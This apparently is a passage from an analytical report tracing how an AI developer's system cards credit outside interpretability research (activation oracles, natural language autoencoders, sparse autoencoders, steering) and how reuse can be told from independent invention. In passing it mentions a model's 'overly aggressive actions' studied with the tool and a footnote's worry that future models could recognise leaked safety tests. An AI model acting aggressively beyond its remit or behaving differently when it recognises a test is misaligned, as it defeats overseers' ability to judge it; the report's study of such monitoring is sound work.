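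Even a thorough disclosure may not show whether outside research influenced a developer. Anthropic could describe every step of its training without saying where it got the ideas. Readers know more than usual about the origins of inoculation prompting because the researchers published their affiliations, thanked one another and explained how the two groups came to use the same name for it.

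## What happens when an outside method reappears under a new name?

A new name can reflect a real change in a method and still make the method's origin harder to trace. Between February and May 2026, Anthropic used three names for a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary language. The tool's history is fairly well documented, so readers can check whether the new names made sense and how much of the original research came from outside the company.

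### One tool, three names

The first name comes from *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), in which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to take in activations and answer questions about them. They called these models activation oracles.

In February 2026, Anthropic listed activation oracles among the methods in its card for Claude Opus 4.6, "building on our work in Karvonen et al." Its version wrote a free-form explanation of each activation, 256 tokens (word fragments) long, whereas the original answered questions. Anthropic said it would explain the training in forthcoming work.

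In the Mythos Preview card in April, Anthropic renamed the tool "activation verbalizer" because Karvonen and colleagues had trained theirs on examples with known correct answers (supervised training), while Anthropic trained its own without them (unsupervised training).

The promised paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), came out on 7 May. It described a pair of models that work together, called a natural language autoencoder. One of the two models is the activation verbalizer.

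| Date (2026) | Document | Name of the tool | How Anthropic treats the December paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 card | Activation oracle | As "our work", on which it builds |
| April | Mythos Preview card | Activation verbalizer | As an approach that differs from its own |
| May | Research paper | Natural language autoencoder | As one of several related methods |

The three names belong to one line of work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they used natural language autoencoders in the safety testing of Opus 4.6, and their examples match those in the February card. In both documents, the tool reads the model's activations partway through a rhyme about a carrot and finds signs that the word "rabbit" is coming. Both also describe an early version of Opus 4.6 that answered some English prompts in Russian.

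### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model that researchers want to study. They use it in four steps:

1. Run the original model on some text and record its activations.
2. Write a question about them, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", with a placeholder for each activation.
3. Give the question to the oracle and add the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders.
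4. Read the answer.

The recorded activations could be much larger or smaller than the oracle's own, so Karvonen and colleagues rescale them in the third step:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the recorded activation, h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives the result the same length as h.

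The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, a model has been told to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about that behaviour from the model's activations. In the second, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. The researchers already know the answers in both cases. In the third, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from, which works with any text and requires no labels.

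Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on harder problems. One test used 20 models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that also worked by looking inside the model. On three of the four main tests, the oracles did at least as well as any other method, including methods that only involve talking to the model. The oracles also made frequent mistakes and tended to answer even when they had little evidence.

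### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a system that compresses something and then tries to rebuild it. In this case, the compressed version is a piece of ordinary text:

1. Take an activation, h, from the model under study.
2. Have the activation verbalizer turn h into a description, z.
3. Have a second model, the activation reconstructor, turn z back into an activation, ĥ, without access to h.
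4. Compare ĥ with h, and adjust both models to make the difference smaller.

Training minimises the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

If a description leaves out something important, the reconstructor will probably do worse. Reinforcement learning gives the verbalizer higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors, so training favors including whatever helps the reconstructor most.

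Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report their results as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

In this formula, h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, which is good for a few paragraphs of text, but a lot is still missing. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give, so the typical distance from the true activation is still about 55% as large (the square root of 0.3).

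The score also doesn't measure whether the descriptions are true. For example, the description of the carrot rhyme included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the passage didn't mention. Invented details like these stayed about as common throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

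Statements were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several nearby words. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for their themes and tries to confirm important findings by other means. It can easily check claims about the text against the text itself, but false claims about what the model was "thinking" are harder to catch, and claims about the model's thinking matter most in a safety test.

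The two models might also develop a private code, in which words lose their ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning carries most of the information.

### Was the reason for the new name a good one?

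Anthropic's reason fairly describes the main difference. The oracle learns largely by answering questions with known answers, whereas the verbalizer's main training stage uses only the reconstruction error.

When Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, the researchers had no clear idea why, so they wouldn't have known what to ask an oracle. The free-form descriptions showed that the model had inferred very early that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" might lead an oracle to guess yes.

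But neither method is purely one or the other. Karvonen and colleagues describe their word-prediction task as self-supervised, and it made up 60% of the examples in one version of their training data. They also sometimes asked the oracle an open-ended question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", which is quite close to what Anthropic's verbalizer does.

The autoencoder's training begins with a supervised stage, in which Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of short texts and the two models are trained on pairs of activations and summaries. This stage alone typically brings the fraction explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. When the researchers left it out of early experiments, some runs ended in garbled text even though the reconstructions were improving. The readable output that makes the method useful therefore depends partly on supervised training.

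The two methods are similar enough that researchers can turn one into the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their verbalizer to answer questions, which made it an activation oracle. It did better than a model that hadn't first been trained to describe activations. However, simpler initial training, similar to the word-prediction task in the December paper, often worked about as well and used fewer resources.

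The autoencoder also takes more computation to train. For one open 27-billion-parameter model, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 processors, or about 576 processor-hours. Karvonen and colleagues needed 90 hours on a somewhat newer type of processor for a 70-billion-parameter model. A company would hardly choose the method that needs more computation if it were just a new name for the other one.

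The timing of the change is a little odd. In April, Anthropic explained the new name by saying that its oracles weren't trained to answer researchers' questions, but it had already said this in February, when it used the old name. It may simply have wanted consistent terms before the May paper.

The word "verbalizer" doesn't mark the difference clearly either. Karvonen and colleagues had already used "activation verbalization" for this general type of method, and in one place called their own oracle "the verbalizer". A reader who knew only the two names couldn't tell which method was supervised. Still, Anthropic gave the old name and cited the paper in the same sentence, so it doesn't seem to have been trying to hide the connection.

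### Earlier work that the card leaves out

The passage on methods in the Mythos Preview card cites only Karvonen and colleagues for this type of tool. In the May paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit a much longer list of earlier work:

- Ghandeharioun and others, and separately Chen and others, inserted activations into a model's prompt and had it describe them without any special training. Both papers are from 2024.
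- Pan and others trained a model in 2024 to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues write that their own work "directly builds on" this paper.
- Costarelli and others also trained models to interpret activations in 2024, including activations from a different model.
- Choi and others trained a model in 2025 to describe what another model believes about its user.
- Huang and others made a model answer questions through a limited set of concepts, so that each answer has a visible basis in the activation.
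- HyperSteer is a method that works in the opposite direction, from text to activations. It is the closest precedent they found for the reconstructor.

They also mention a closely related method that Chalnev developed at about the same time.

Readers wouldn't expect a system card's short list of methods to include a full history of each tool. Those who follow the card's footnote to the December paper will find Pan, Ghandeharioun, Chen, Costarelli and Choi credited. But someone who reads only the card would probably think that Karvonen and colleagues came up with the whole idea of describing activations in words.

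Pan and others may be the most important omission. Their data made up one of the three parts of the oracle's training in Karvonen and colleagues' work, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it again to turn the verbalizer into an oracle. In one technical respect, Anthropic's tool is closer to Pan and others' 2024 method than to Karvonen and colleagues' December one, because it replaces the placeholder with the activation instead of adding the two together.

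The idea of rebuilding an activation from its description has a different source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that Roger and Greenblatt independently proposed something similar in 2023, under the name Consistency Lens. Roger, who had joined Anthropic by 2025, also advised the project early on. The acknowledgements don't give either man's employer in 2023, so we can't tell from them whether the idea came from outside.

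In documents for a wider audience, Anthropic gives less detail about earlier work. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement accompanying the paper, mentions similar techniques by "Anthropic and many other researchers" but doesn't name any of them.

### Was the December paper outside research?

The December paper was joint research. Four of its 11 authors (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and Marks) gave Anthropic as their affiliation. The others came from the AI safety nonprofit Truthful AI, the training programme MATS and three universities.

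The December paper's four Anthropic authors all worked on the May paper too. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and Ong are its joint first authors, and Marks is listed last. The May paper has 20 authors, all under Anthropic's name, and none of the seven outside authors from December is among them. Two more of the 20, Mossing and Lindsey, were thanked in the December paper for useful discussions.

According to the December paper's statement of contributions, Karvonen led the project as a MATS fellow, built the training system, ran most of the experiments and wrote the first draft. Evans of Truthful AI and Marks of Anthropic jointly supervised the project. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and Ong ran all the experiments on Claude Haiku 3.5, a model whose weights Anthropic doesn't release. Outsiders therefore did most of the work, but Anthropic's staff helped direct it and made it possible to test the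 method on a commercial model.

The wording of either card could mislead a reader about who did the research. In February, Anthropic called the paper "our work", which makes it sound like in-house research. In April, it referred to "the supervised approach introduced in Karvonen et al.", which makes it sound like outside research. Under this report's definitions, the paper is joint research in both cards, which also settles how to classify the one doubtful reference in the earlier count of five tools.

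It is harder to say how much the December paper contributed to the autoencoder. "Building on our work" suggests that Anthropic started from the oracle and modified it. But Fraser-Taliente invented the autoencoder method while in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the acknowledgements don't say when. Anthropic was using a version of the tool less than two months after the December paper, so the work may well have started before the paper came out. The same people were involved in both projects, and ideas could have passed in either direction.

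The February card does clearly use one finding from the December paper. Karvonen and colleagues had shown that an oracle trained on one version of a model also works on later, fine-tuned versions. Anthropic trained its tool on an early version of Opus 4.6 and kept using the tool as the model changed. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its experience was consistent with their results.

### What a text search would find

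In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used the successor to activation oracles throughout its study of the model's overly aggressive actions, often under the abbreviation "AV", which a search for either full name would miss. Somebody studying the December paper's influence who searched Anthropic's cards for "activation oracle" would find the term in this card's list of methods, in the sentence about the new name and in the paper's title. They could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had tried activation oracles and moved on to something else.

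A search for the newest name, "natural language autoencoder", would find nothing in the two cards' lists of methods, which use only the older names. To connect that name to the cards, a reader would need the May paper or its announcement, which both mention that Anthropic used the method when it tested Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Searching for the surname "Karvonen" works better because it appears in both lists, but Anthropic could have left it out of the April list if it hadn't needed to explain the change.

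The old name could also mislead, because in February "activation oracle" referred both to a model that answers questions and to Anthropic's tool, which doesn't. Someone searching for the term would have matched the card to the December paper and might have concluded that Anthropic was using the published method unchanged. The new name made the connection harder to find but described what Anthropic was doing more accurately.

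One solution is to search for what a method does as well as for its name. Here, the search would cover any tool that takes in activations and produces text. A person would then have to read each passage and compare the tools' inputs, outputs and training. This is slow, but it would find all three versions and show how they differ.

### When a company cites its own card

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic writes that it trained its verbalizer "following the approach used in the Claude Opus 4.6 System Card", and links to that card. Citing it is sensible because the February tool was closer to the April one than anything in the December paper. But each time a company refers readers to its previous card, they have to follow one more reference to reach the original research.

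In another example, involving a different tool, Anthropic introduces the monitoring of activations in the Claude Opus 4.7 card with the words "As in the Claude Mythos Preview System Card". According to the Mythos Preview card, this monitoring relies on sparse autoencoders, which are listed without a source both there and in the Opus 4.6 card. Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, credit two 2023 papers, one by Cunningham and others and one by Bricken and others at Anthropic. A reader who follows Anthropic's references from card to card would find neither paper in these lists.

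Anthropic describes a procedure, uses it again for the next model and cites the earlier description. After a few models, the procedure looks like something the company has always done, even though each reference may be accurate.

The May paper gives Anthropic something better to cite. Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4.8 three weeks later, and a link to the paper in that card or any since would lead readers to a proper account of earlier work. But anyone who classified the link by its authors would correctly record it as Anthropic's own research. The joint paper from December would be one step further back, and the 2024 paper by Pan and others, which doesn't carry Anthropic's name in either author list, would be a step beyond that.

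The verbalizer's origin therefore depends on how far back one traces it. The first link in the April passage leads to Anthropic's own card, that card leads to joint research, and the joint research builds on Pan and others. Nearly every method has outside sources if traced far enough, so anyone counting references needs a rule for when to stop. A reasonable rule is to stop at the most recent work whose procedure the developer follows and to record earlier sources separately. Even then, careful readers could disagree about the verbalizer. One might choose the December paper because Anthropic said it was building on it, while another might choose Anthropic's own work because the December paper contains no reconstructor.

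## How can uncited reuse be told apart from independent invention?

Anthropic gives no source for sparse autoencoders or activation steering in the Mythos Preview card's list of methods, although outside researchers published papers on both in 2023. Dates, technical details and personal contacts can often show whether a developer drew on outside work, but they are much less useful for working out why the developer didn't cite it.

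### Four explanations for a missing citation

A developer may not cite a method because it is too well known to need a citation. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". An idea becomes such a normal part of a field that people stop naming its source, just as engineers don't cite Newton when they use calculus. The missing citation is then a sign of the work's influence, which a count of references would miss.

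When a system card describes a method without citing a source, the developer may have invented it independently, or its staff may have taken it from someone else without giving credit. The reason for the missing credit could be anything from deliberate concealment to an engineer forgetting where she read about the method. Research papers have fairly strict norms about giving credit, but no settled rule requires a system card to give a source for every method.

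Finally, a developer may leave things out on purpose. In a footnote on its automated behavioral audit, Anthropic explains that if it published its test scenarios, they could end up in the training data of future models, which might then recognise the tests. This is a good reason to withhold the scenarios, but not much of a reason to withhold where the method came from. Anthropic says in the same footnote that the audit's basic design resembles Petri, its own open tool, so it could describe the design's origin without revealing the scenarios.

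Only independent invention rules out use of the outside work. The other explanations can overlap. For example, a company might take a method without credit and also have good reasons for keeping the details private.

### Chalnev's parallel method

Natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into text and then rebuild the activation from the text, are a documented case of parallel work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that Chalnev "independently arrived at a closely related approach" and that they learned of Chalnev's work while preparing their paper.

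Chalnev compares the idea to translation in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. If you translate a sentence into another language and back, you should get roughly the original sentence. Chalnev trained one model to translate activations from Qwen3-8B, an open model, into text, and a second to translate the text back into activations.

| Choice | Chalnev | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training at the start | About 50,000 examples of answering questions about activations and predicting nearby words | Summaries of short texts, written by Claude Opus 4.5 |
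| How the activation enters the first model | Added to the model's own activation | Put in place of a placeholder |
| How the second model produces an activation | From a weighted average over the whole description | From the last token of its input |
| Measure of success | Cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) | Squared error |
| Reinforcement learning | An algorithm called GRPO, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model | The same algorithm for its open models, also with a penalty for drifting |

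The two methods have the same overall plan but differ in many details. Someone copying the method would have had little reason to change so many. Both use GRPO, but this is weak evidence of copying because GRPO is a common choice for training language models.

The difference in how they measured success is smaller than it looks. For two vectors of length 1, the squared error and the cosine similarity have a fixed relationship:

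‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 cos(h, ĥ)

Lowering one measure therefore raises the other. Anthropic scales the activations it studies to length 1. If the rebuilt activations are also about that long, the two groups were rewarding nearly the same thing. A reader who compared only the names of the measures would count this as a difference.

Both projects also built on earlier work on activation oracles. Chalnev's post opens by praising that work, and Chalnev used the same method of inserting activations and took two test datasets from the project's public code. Karvonen and colleagues, who developed activation oracles, included Anthropic staff, and Anthropic published an account of the work on its alignment site. "Independently" can therefore apply only to what came after activation oracles, mainly the idea of training the describer by rebuilding the activation.

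Anthropic made the claim of independence, and it has some interest in seeming original. But it didn't have to mention Chalnev, and doing so meant sharing credit. Chalnev is also unlikely to have got the idea from Anthropic's February card, because the company hadn't yet explained how it trained its tool.

A reader commented on *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* that "Natural Language Autoencoder" would be another logical name for the technique. If that reader hadn't heard of Anthropic's work, which uses the same name, they came up with it independently because it describes the method. A shared name is better evidence of copying when it is arbitrary than when it is descriptive.

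### Sparse autoencoders

The history of sparse autoencoders is less straightforward. Researchers began using them on language models because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In one small model, a neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in its activation space.

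A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x is an activation, and c is a list of numbers measuring how strongly each feature is present. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. The autoencoder learns the matrix M and the list b, and Mᵀ (M with its rows and columns swapped) turns the features back into an activation, x̂. The first part of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by α, penalizes using many features at once.

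Cunningham and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit research groups EleutherAI and Apollo Research, among other places, released their paper in September 2023. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), all at Anthropic, published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October. They used the same basic method but trained on 8 billion activations, compared with 5 to 50 million in the September paper.

Ideas had been moving in both directions between Anthropic and the outside group for a year, though the dates alone might suggest that Anthropic followed. In September 2022, Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* suggested dictionary learning, the general approach that includes sparse autoencoders, as one of three possible solutions. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge then tried sparse autoencoders and published an interim report. Cunningham and colleagues built on that report and cited the Anthropic paper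 for the idea of superposition.

References disagree on the date of the interim report. Cunningham and colleagues list it under 2023, while *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) gives 2022. The order of events is the same either way, but if two works had appeared closer together, such a discrepancy could change which one seemed to come first.

Bricken and colleagues cite both the interim report and the September paper, and call the outside work a "parallel investigation" that their own 2022 paper had motivated. They write that Sharkey and his co-authors deserve credit for focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several options. But in their statement of contributions, they credit Bricken with first implementing and advocating the method inside Anthropic.

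The groups also read each other's drafts. Cunningham and colleagues thank Adam Jermyn, one of the Anthropic paper's five core contributors, for comments on earlier versions. Bricken and colleagues thank four of the September paper's five authors. Anthropic supplied much of the general strategy and outsiders were the first to focus on the particular tool, so neither "independent invention" nor "uncited reuse" describes this well.

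Bricken and colleagues gave proper credit in 2023, but Anthropic gave none in the Mythos Preview card's list of methods, most likely because it considered the method familiar. It didn't cite its own 2023 paper there either, as it probably would have if it wanted to claim the method for itself. Elsewhere in the card, one sentence lists the techniques used in the alignment assessment. Anthropic adds footnotes for two recent ones, activation verbalizers and a way of sampling text in voices other than the assistant's, but none for dictionary learning, steering or probing.

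Another possible explanation for this pattern is that Anthropic may be more likely to cite research in which its own staff took part, since Marks of Anthropic is an author of both papers in those footnotes. Sparse autoencoders may be familiar enough to need no citation in a system card, but Merton's process is far from complete, because specialists still cite the originals. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), for example, cites both 2023 papers.

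### Activation steering

For activation steering, the gap between the outside papers and Anthropic's persona vectors is much longer. Turner and others described a simple version in August 2023, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023):

1. Choose two contrasting prompts, such as a cheerful one and a gloomy one.
2. Run the model on each and record its activations at the same layer.
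3. Subtract one set of activations from the other.
4. Multiply the difference by a number that sets the strength, and add the result to the model's activations while it writes.

In symbols, the new activation is

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

where h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two prompts and c is the strength. Turner and others weren't the first to steer language models, and they cite work on the subject from 2022.

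In *Representation Engineering* (October 2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues presented a broader set of methods for reading and controlling what a model represents, including honesty and power-seeking. They worked at the Center for AI Safety, EleutherAI and several universities, and none listed Anthropic as an affiliation. By December, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* had applied a related method to a Meta model and cited the paper by Turner and others under its earlier title, *Activation addition*.

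Chen and others published their work on persona vectors in July 2025, almost two years after Turner's paper. Their method, which contrasts personalities, is close to the third step above. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also describes steering with vectors made from "contrastive sets of prompts", which is even closer to that step.

Anthropic seems unlikely to have come up with this kind of steering without knowing about the earlier papers. They had been public for a long time, and Zou and colleagues had released their code. But the dates show only that Anthropic could have learned from them.

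Anthropic also had its own route to another kind of steering. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues listed changing a network's behaviour "in predictable ways" as a possible use of the features they had found. The Mythos Preview card includes steering both with such features and with contrasting prompts. A coder who recorded "activation steering" as one method with one origin would leave out one of the two histories.

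A reader who followed the card's references would reach the 2025 paper on persona vectors first, and might think research on the subject began there.

### Which clues are worth most?

Dates are the easiest clue to check, and they can rule out copying if the supposed source didn't exist yet. But people often hear about research before it is published, so a publication date shows only the latest point at which an idea became available. Jermyn had seen a draft of the September 2023 paper, so at least one person at Anthropic knew about the work before the public did.

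Shared technical choices are useful evidence of copying only if they are arbitrary. Both groups in 2023 used ReLU, a penalty on the total size of the features, the Adam optimiser and the Pile, a public collection of text, but these were all ordinary choices. Cunningham and colleagues also set α to 0.00086 in some experiments. Finding that number in a developer's code would be quite strong evidence of copying, because someone choosing a value from scratch would be more likely to try 0.001.

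Differences between methods can also wrongly suggest that two groups worked separately. Cunningham and colleagues mainly used one matrix both to detect features and to rebuild activations, while Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used two. But the two groups mostly studied different parts of the model. Cunningham and colleagues had found that two matrices preserved more features in the part that Anthropic studied, so someone carefully copying their method would have made the same change.

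Similar findings are weak evidence of copying, because two groups studying similar things should find similar results. Bricken and colleagues trained two small models separately, from different random starting points, and looked for matching features. The median correlation between a feature in one model and its closest match in the other was 0.72. The team also found a feature for German text much like one an outside researcher had reported.

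Matching code would be more convincing evidence of reuse, especially if it contained the same mistakes or odd file names. Chalnev credits the activation oracles project for its datasets. Developers rarely publish the code behind their system cards, so outsiders can seldom compare it, but a developer's own auditors could.

When researchers change jobs, they can bring knowledge of outside work to a company without anyone there reading a paper. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues thanked a team at OpenAI that included Daniel Mossing and Jeff Wu for discussions about their experiments. Both names appear on Anthropic's natural language autoencoder paper three years later, and they are probably the same people. The overlap doesn't show that either man brought a particular method with him, and researchers in a small field tend to know one another anyway.

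The best clue the public can check is usually outside work that a developer cites in its own research but not in its system card. Bricken and colleagues' references show that people at Anthropic knew in 2023 about the outside work on sparse autoencoders. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' citation of Chalnev shows that researchers can know about outside work by the time they publish without having started from it.

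### An invented example with numbers

Likelihood ratios can combine clues like these. Each ratio is the probability of seeing a clue if the developer used the outside work, divided by the probability of seeing it if the developer didn't. A ratio above 1 favours use, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer describes a monitoring method in a system card without citing a source, and a university group published a paper on a similar method a year earlier. Before looking at the details, an investigator puts the odds that the developer used the paper at 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. She then finds three clues.

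| Invented clue | Probability if the developer used the paper | Probability if it didn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Both use the same odd setting | 30% | 3% | 10 |
| B: Both leave out the same test questions | 40% | 8% | 5 |
| C: An author of the paper had joined the developer | 20% | 10% | 2 |

If the clues don't depend on each other, she can multiply the ratios:

new odds = 1/4 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 25

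Odds of 25 to 1 mean a probability of about 96% (25/26), which looks close to proof.

Then she discovers that the odd setting and the missing questions are both defaults in a popular software package. A developer that had never read the paper could have downloaded the package and matched it on both. Clue B is now much less informative. Suppose that once two projects share the setting, there is an 80% chance that they also leave out the same questions, whether or not the developer used the paper. The correct ratio for B is then

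P(B given A and use) / P(B given A and no use) = 80% / 80% = 1

So B adds nothing to A, and the calculation becomes

new odds = 1/4 × 10 × 1 × 2 = 5

The developer probably still used the paper, with a probability of about 83%, but the chance that it didn't is about one in six rather than one in 26. Multiplying the original ratios gave the lower figure because it counted the same fact twice.

One good clue pointing to independent invention could reverse the result. Suppose a dated notebook shows that the developer had the method working before the paper came out. The investigator gives this a 2% chance if the developer used the paper (its staff might have seen a draft) and a 40% chance if it didn't, so the ratio is 0.05. If this clue doesn't depend on the others, the odds fall from 5 back to her starting odds of 0.25.

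Real clues are often connected in this way. For sparse autoencoders, the comments on drafts, the acknowledgements and the mutual citations all reflect one relationship between two groups, so counting them as three separate pieces of evidence would make the link look stronger than it is. The probabilities are also uncertain, because nobody has measured how often unconnected groups choose the same settings. The method is more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for producing a precise answer.

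An investigator who concludes that a developer very likely used a method still doesn't know why the developer didn't cite the source. The technical similarities would be the same whether the developer considered the method common knowledge or wanted to hide where it came from. To tell these apart, the investigator would have to look at how the developer treats other methods, including its own.

### What independent invention means for influence

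Counterfactual influence is the difference between what a developer did and what it would have done if the research had not existed. This difference may be small even when a developer openly used an outside method, if it was about to invent the same method anyway.

If a company adopts an outside method in April and would otherwise have finished its own version in July, the outside work brought the method forward by three months. If the company's own version would have been ready in April anyway, the outside work didn't affect the timing. A three-month delay could mean testing several models without the method. Anthropic, for example, published cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 within four months in 2026.

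The September 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders probably had little effect on whether Anthropic did its own study. It came out at most five weeks before that study, and Anthropic could hardly have planned, run and written up such a large project in that time. The earlier interim report could have had more effect. Anthropic was still comparing several approaches after it appeared, and it may have led people there to concentrate on sparse autoencoders sooner. But Bricken and colleagues also had their own reasons for choosing the method, such as its ability to handle very large datasets, and they don't say how much the report affected their choice.

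Steering raises a different problem, because several groups were working on similar ideas at about the same time. Anthropic could have learned much the same thing from either Turner and others or Zou and colleagues, who published two months later. Each paper on its own might therefore have had almost no counterfactual influence, even if Anthropic would never have developed persona vectors without the outside research as a whole. In that case, adding up the papers' separate effects would badly underestimate their combined effect.

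Outside work can be useful even to a developer that would have had the idea anyway, for example by confirming that a result is real. Bricken and colleagues had studied only a one-layer model and didn't know whether the method would work on larger ones. As reasons for optimism, they cited Cunningham and colleagues' results on somewhat larger models and preliminary results of their own. The outside results could have made it easier for Anthropic to justify spending more on the research, though its own results might have been enough.

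Outsiders also produced tools and corrections. Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, to comment on the 2023 paper. He reproduced its main results on an open model and released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and rough training code. He also found that the direction for detecting a feature often differed from the direction for rebuilding it, with a median similarity of 0.5. This supported Anthropic's choice to use two matrices instead of one.

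The largest effect of outside research, and the hardest to trace, may be on the people who do it. Cunningham did his research with help from MATS, the programme in which Karvonen later led the work on activation oracles. Someone who learns to study activations on a small public model can apply those skills to a company's private models. A developer that hires such a person benefits from outside research even if it never uses the methods in their papers, and it would have no reason to mention this in a system card.

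## When does a reference show use, and when does it only lend credibility?

Naming a respected outside group makes a safety claim more convincing even if the group's work affected no decision. Sociologists have argued for about fifty years over how often scientists cite work to make their claims more convincing, and economists have asked inventors whether they used the earlier inventions their patents cite.

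### Debt and persuasion

In the tradition of Robert Merton, authors cite work to acknowledge an intellectual debt. Scientists give their findings away and receive recognition in return, partly through citations. If authors follow this norm, a reference list is a fair record of what influenced them.

In 1977 the sociologist Nigel Gilbert argued instead that authors cite to persuade, because readers are more likely to accept a claim when it comes with a citation to work they respect. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) calls this "rhetorical" citing, as opposed to "substantive" citing of work that influenced the author. An author can cite a work rhetorically without being influenced by it, and so without reading much of it or, in the extreme case, any of it.

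The two views are compatible, since an author can draw on a paper's research and also use its reputation. This report calls a reference "legitimizing" when the author uses only the paper's reputation.

In the best-known attempt to count such references, Moravcsik and Murugesan (1975) classified 706 references in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics from *Physical Review*. According to Nicolaisen's review *Citation Analysis* (2007), they judged 41% to be perfunctory, meaning that the article didn't need them, and 14% to be negative. Other researchers got lower figures. Chubin and Moitra examined 43 physics articles from about the same time and called 20% of the references nonessential. When Cano asked engineers about references in their own articles, they put the share at 26%. The studies used different categories, and authors may also be reluctant to call their own references padding.

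Nicolaisen has a more basic objection to all of these counts. People are often only partly aware of why they cite one work and leave out another, so neither reading their articles nor asking them will fully reveal the reason. Anyone coding how system cards use research has the same problem, because they can see that a sentence cites research to support a conclusion but not whether the writer needed that support.

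Copied mistakes are more objective evidence. A 1975 textbook got one word wrong in the title of an article. Broadus looked at 148 later papers that cited both the book and the article, and found the same wrong title in 23% of them. Those authors probably copied the reference from the textbook, and some may never have opened the article.

In a large survey reported in *Status drives how we cite* (2020), authors rated how much each of their references had influenced them, and famous papers were more likely to have had a major influence. Excluding authors' citations to their own work, 53.6% of references had at most a minor influence. The estimated chance of a major influence rose from 6.2% for a paper with a single citation to 20.6% for one with 10,000. Even among references to the most famous papers, about four in five had no major influence, but an impressive name such as RAND or METR is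 not by itself a reason to dismiss a reference.

### What inventors said about the patents they cited

Patents are probably the closest comparison with system cards that researchers have been able to check. Companies cite earlier work in both for practical reasons, and patents make the inventors' names and addresses public. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty got the idea for their survey in *Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations* (2000) from a research manager who couldn't let them talk to his scientists but pointed out that he couldn't stop them from writing to the addresses on the patents.

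The economists asked each inventor about three earlier patents. The inventor's own patent cited two of them. The third was a "placebo", an uncited patent from the same technical class and year as one of the other two. The questionnaire described all three as cited, so the inventors couldn't simply give the expected answers. The economists received 166 replies, and 214 more to a second survey of inventors of cited patents.

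The inventors knew the cited patents much better than the placebos. More than 80% gave the placebo the lowest familiarity score, while 28% of the answers about cited patents gave one of the top two scores on the five-point scale. But only about 38% of the inventors had learned of the cited invention before or during their own work. About a third learned of it after essentially finishing, and slightly less than a third first heard of it from the survey.

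About 60% named a specific way the cited invention had helped them, most often as a concept they could improve on. That is more than the share who had learned of it in time, so some may have been describing a later benefit or giving it too much credit. Taking all the questions together, Jaffe and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the answers showed a clear flow of knowledge, a quarter a possible one, and half none. They conclude that citations are a noisy signal but still useful for comparing large groups such as countries. A single citation is therefore weak evidence.

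Much of the noise comes from citations added not by the inventor but by patent lawyers and the government examiners who decide whether to grant the patent. The US patent office began marking examiners' citations in 2001. *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows* (Alcácer and Gittelman, 2006) found that examiners had added two-thirds of the citations on the average patent, and every citation on 40% of patents.

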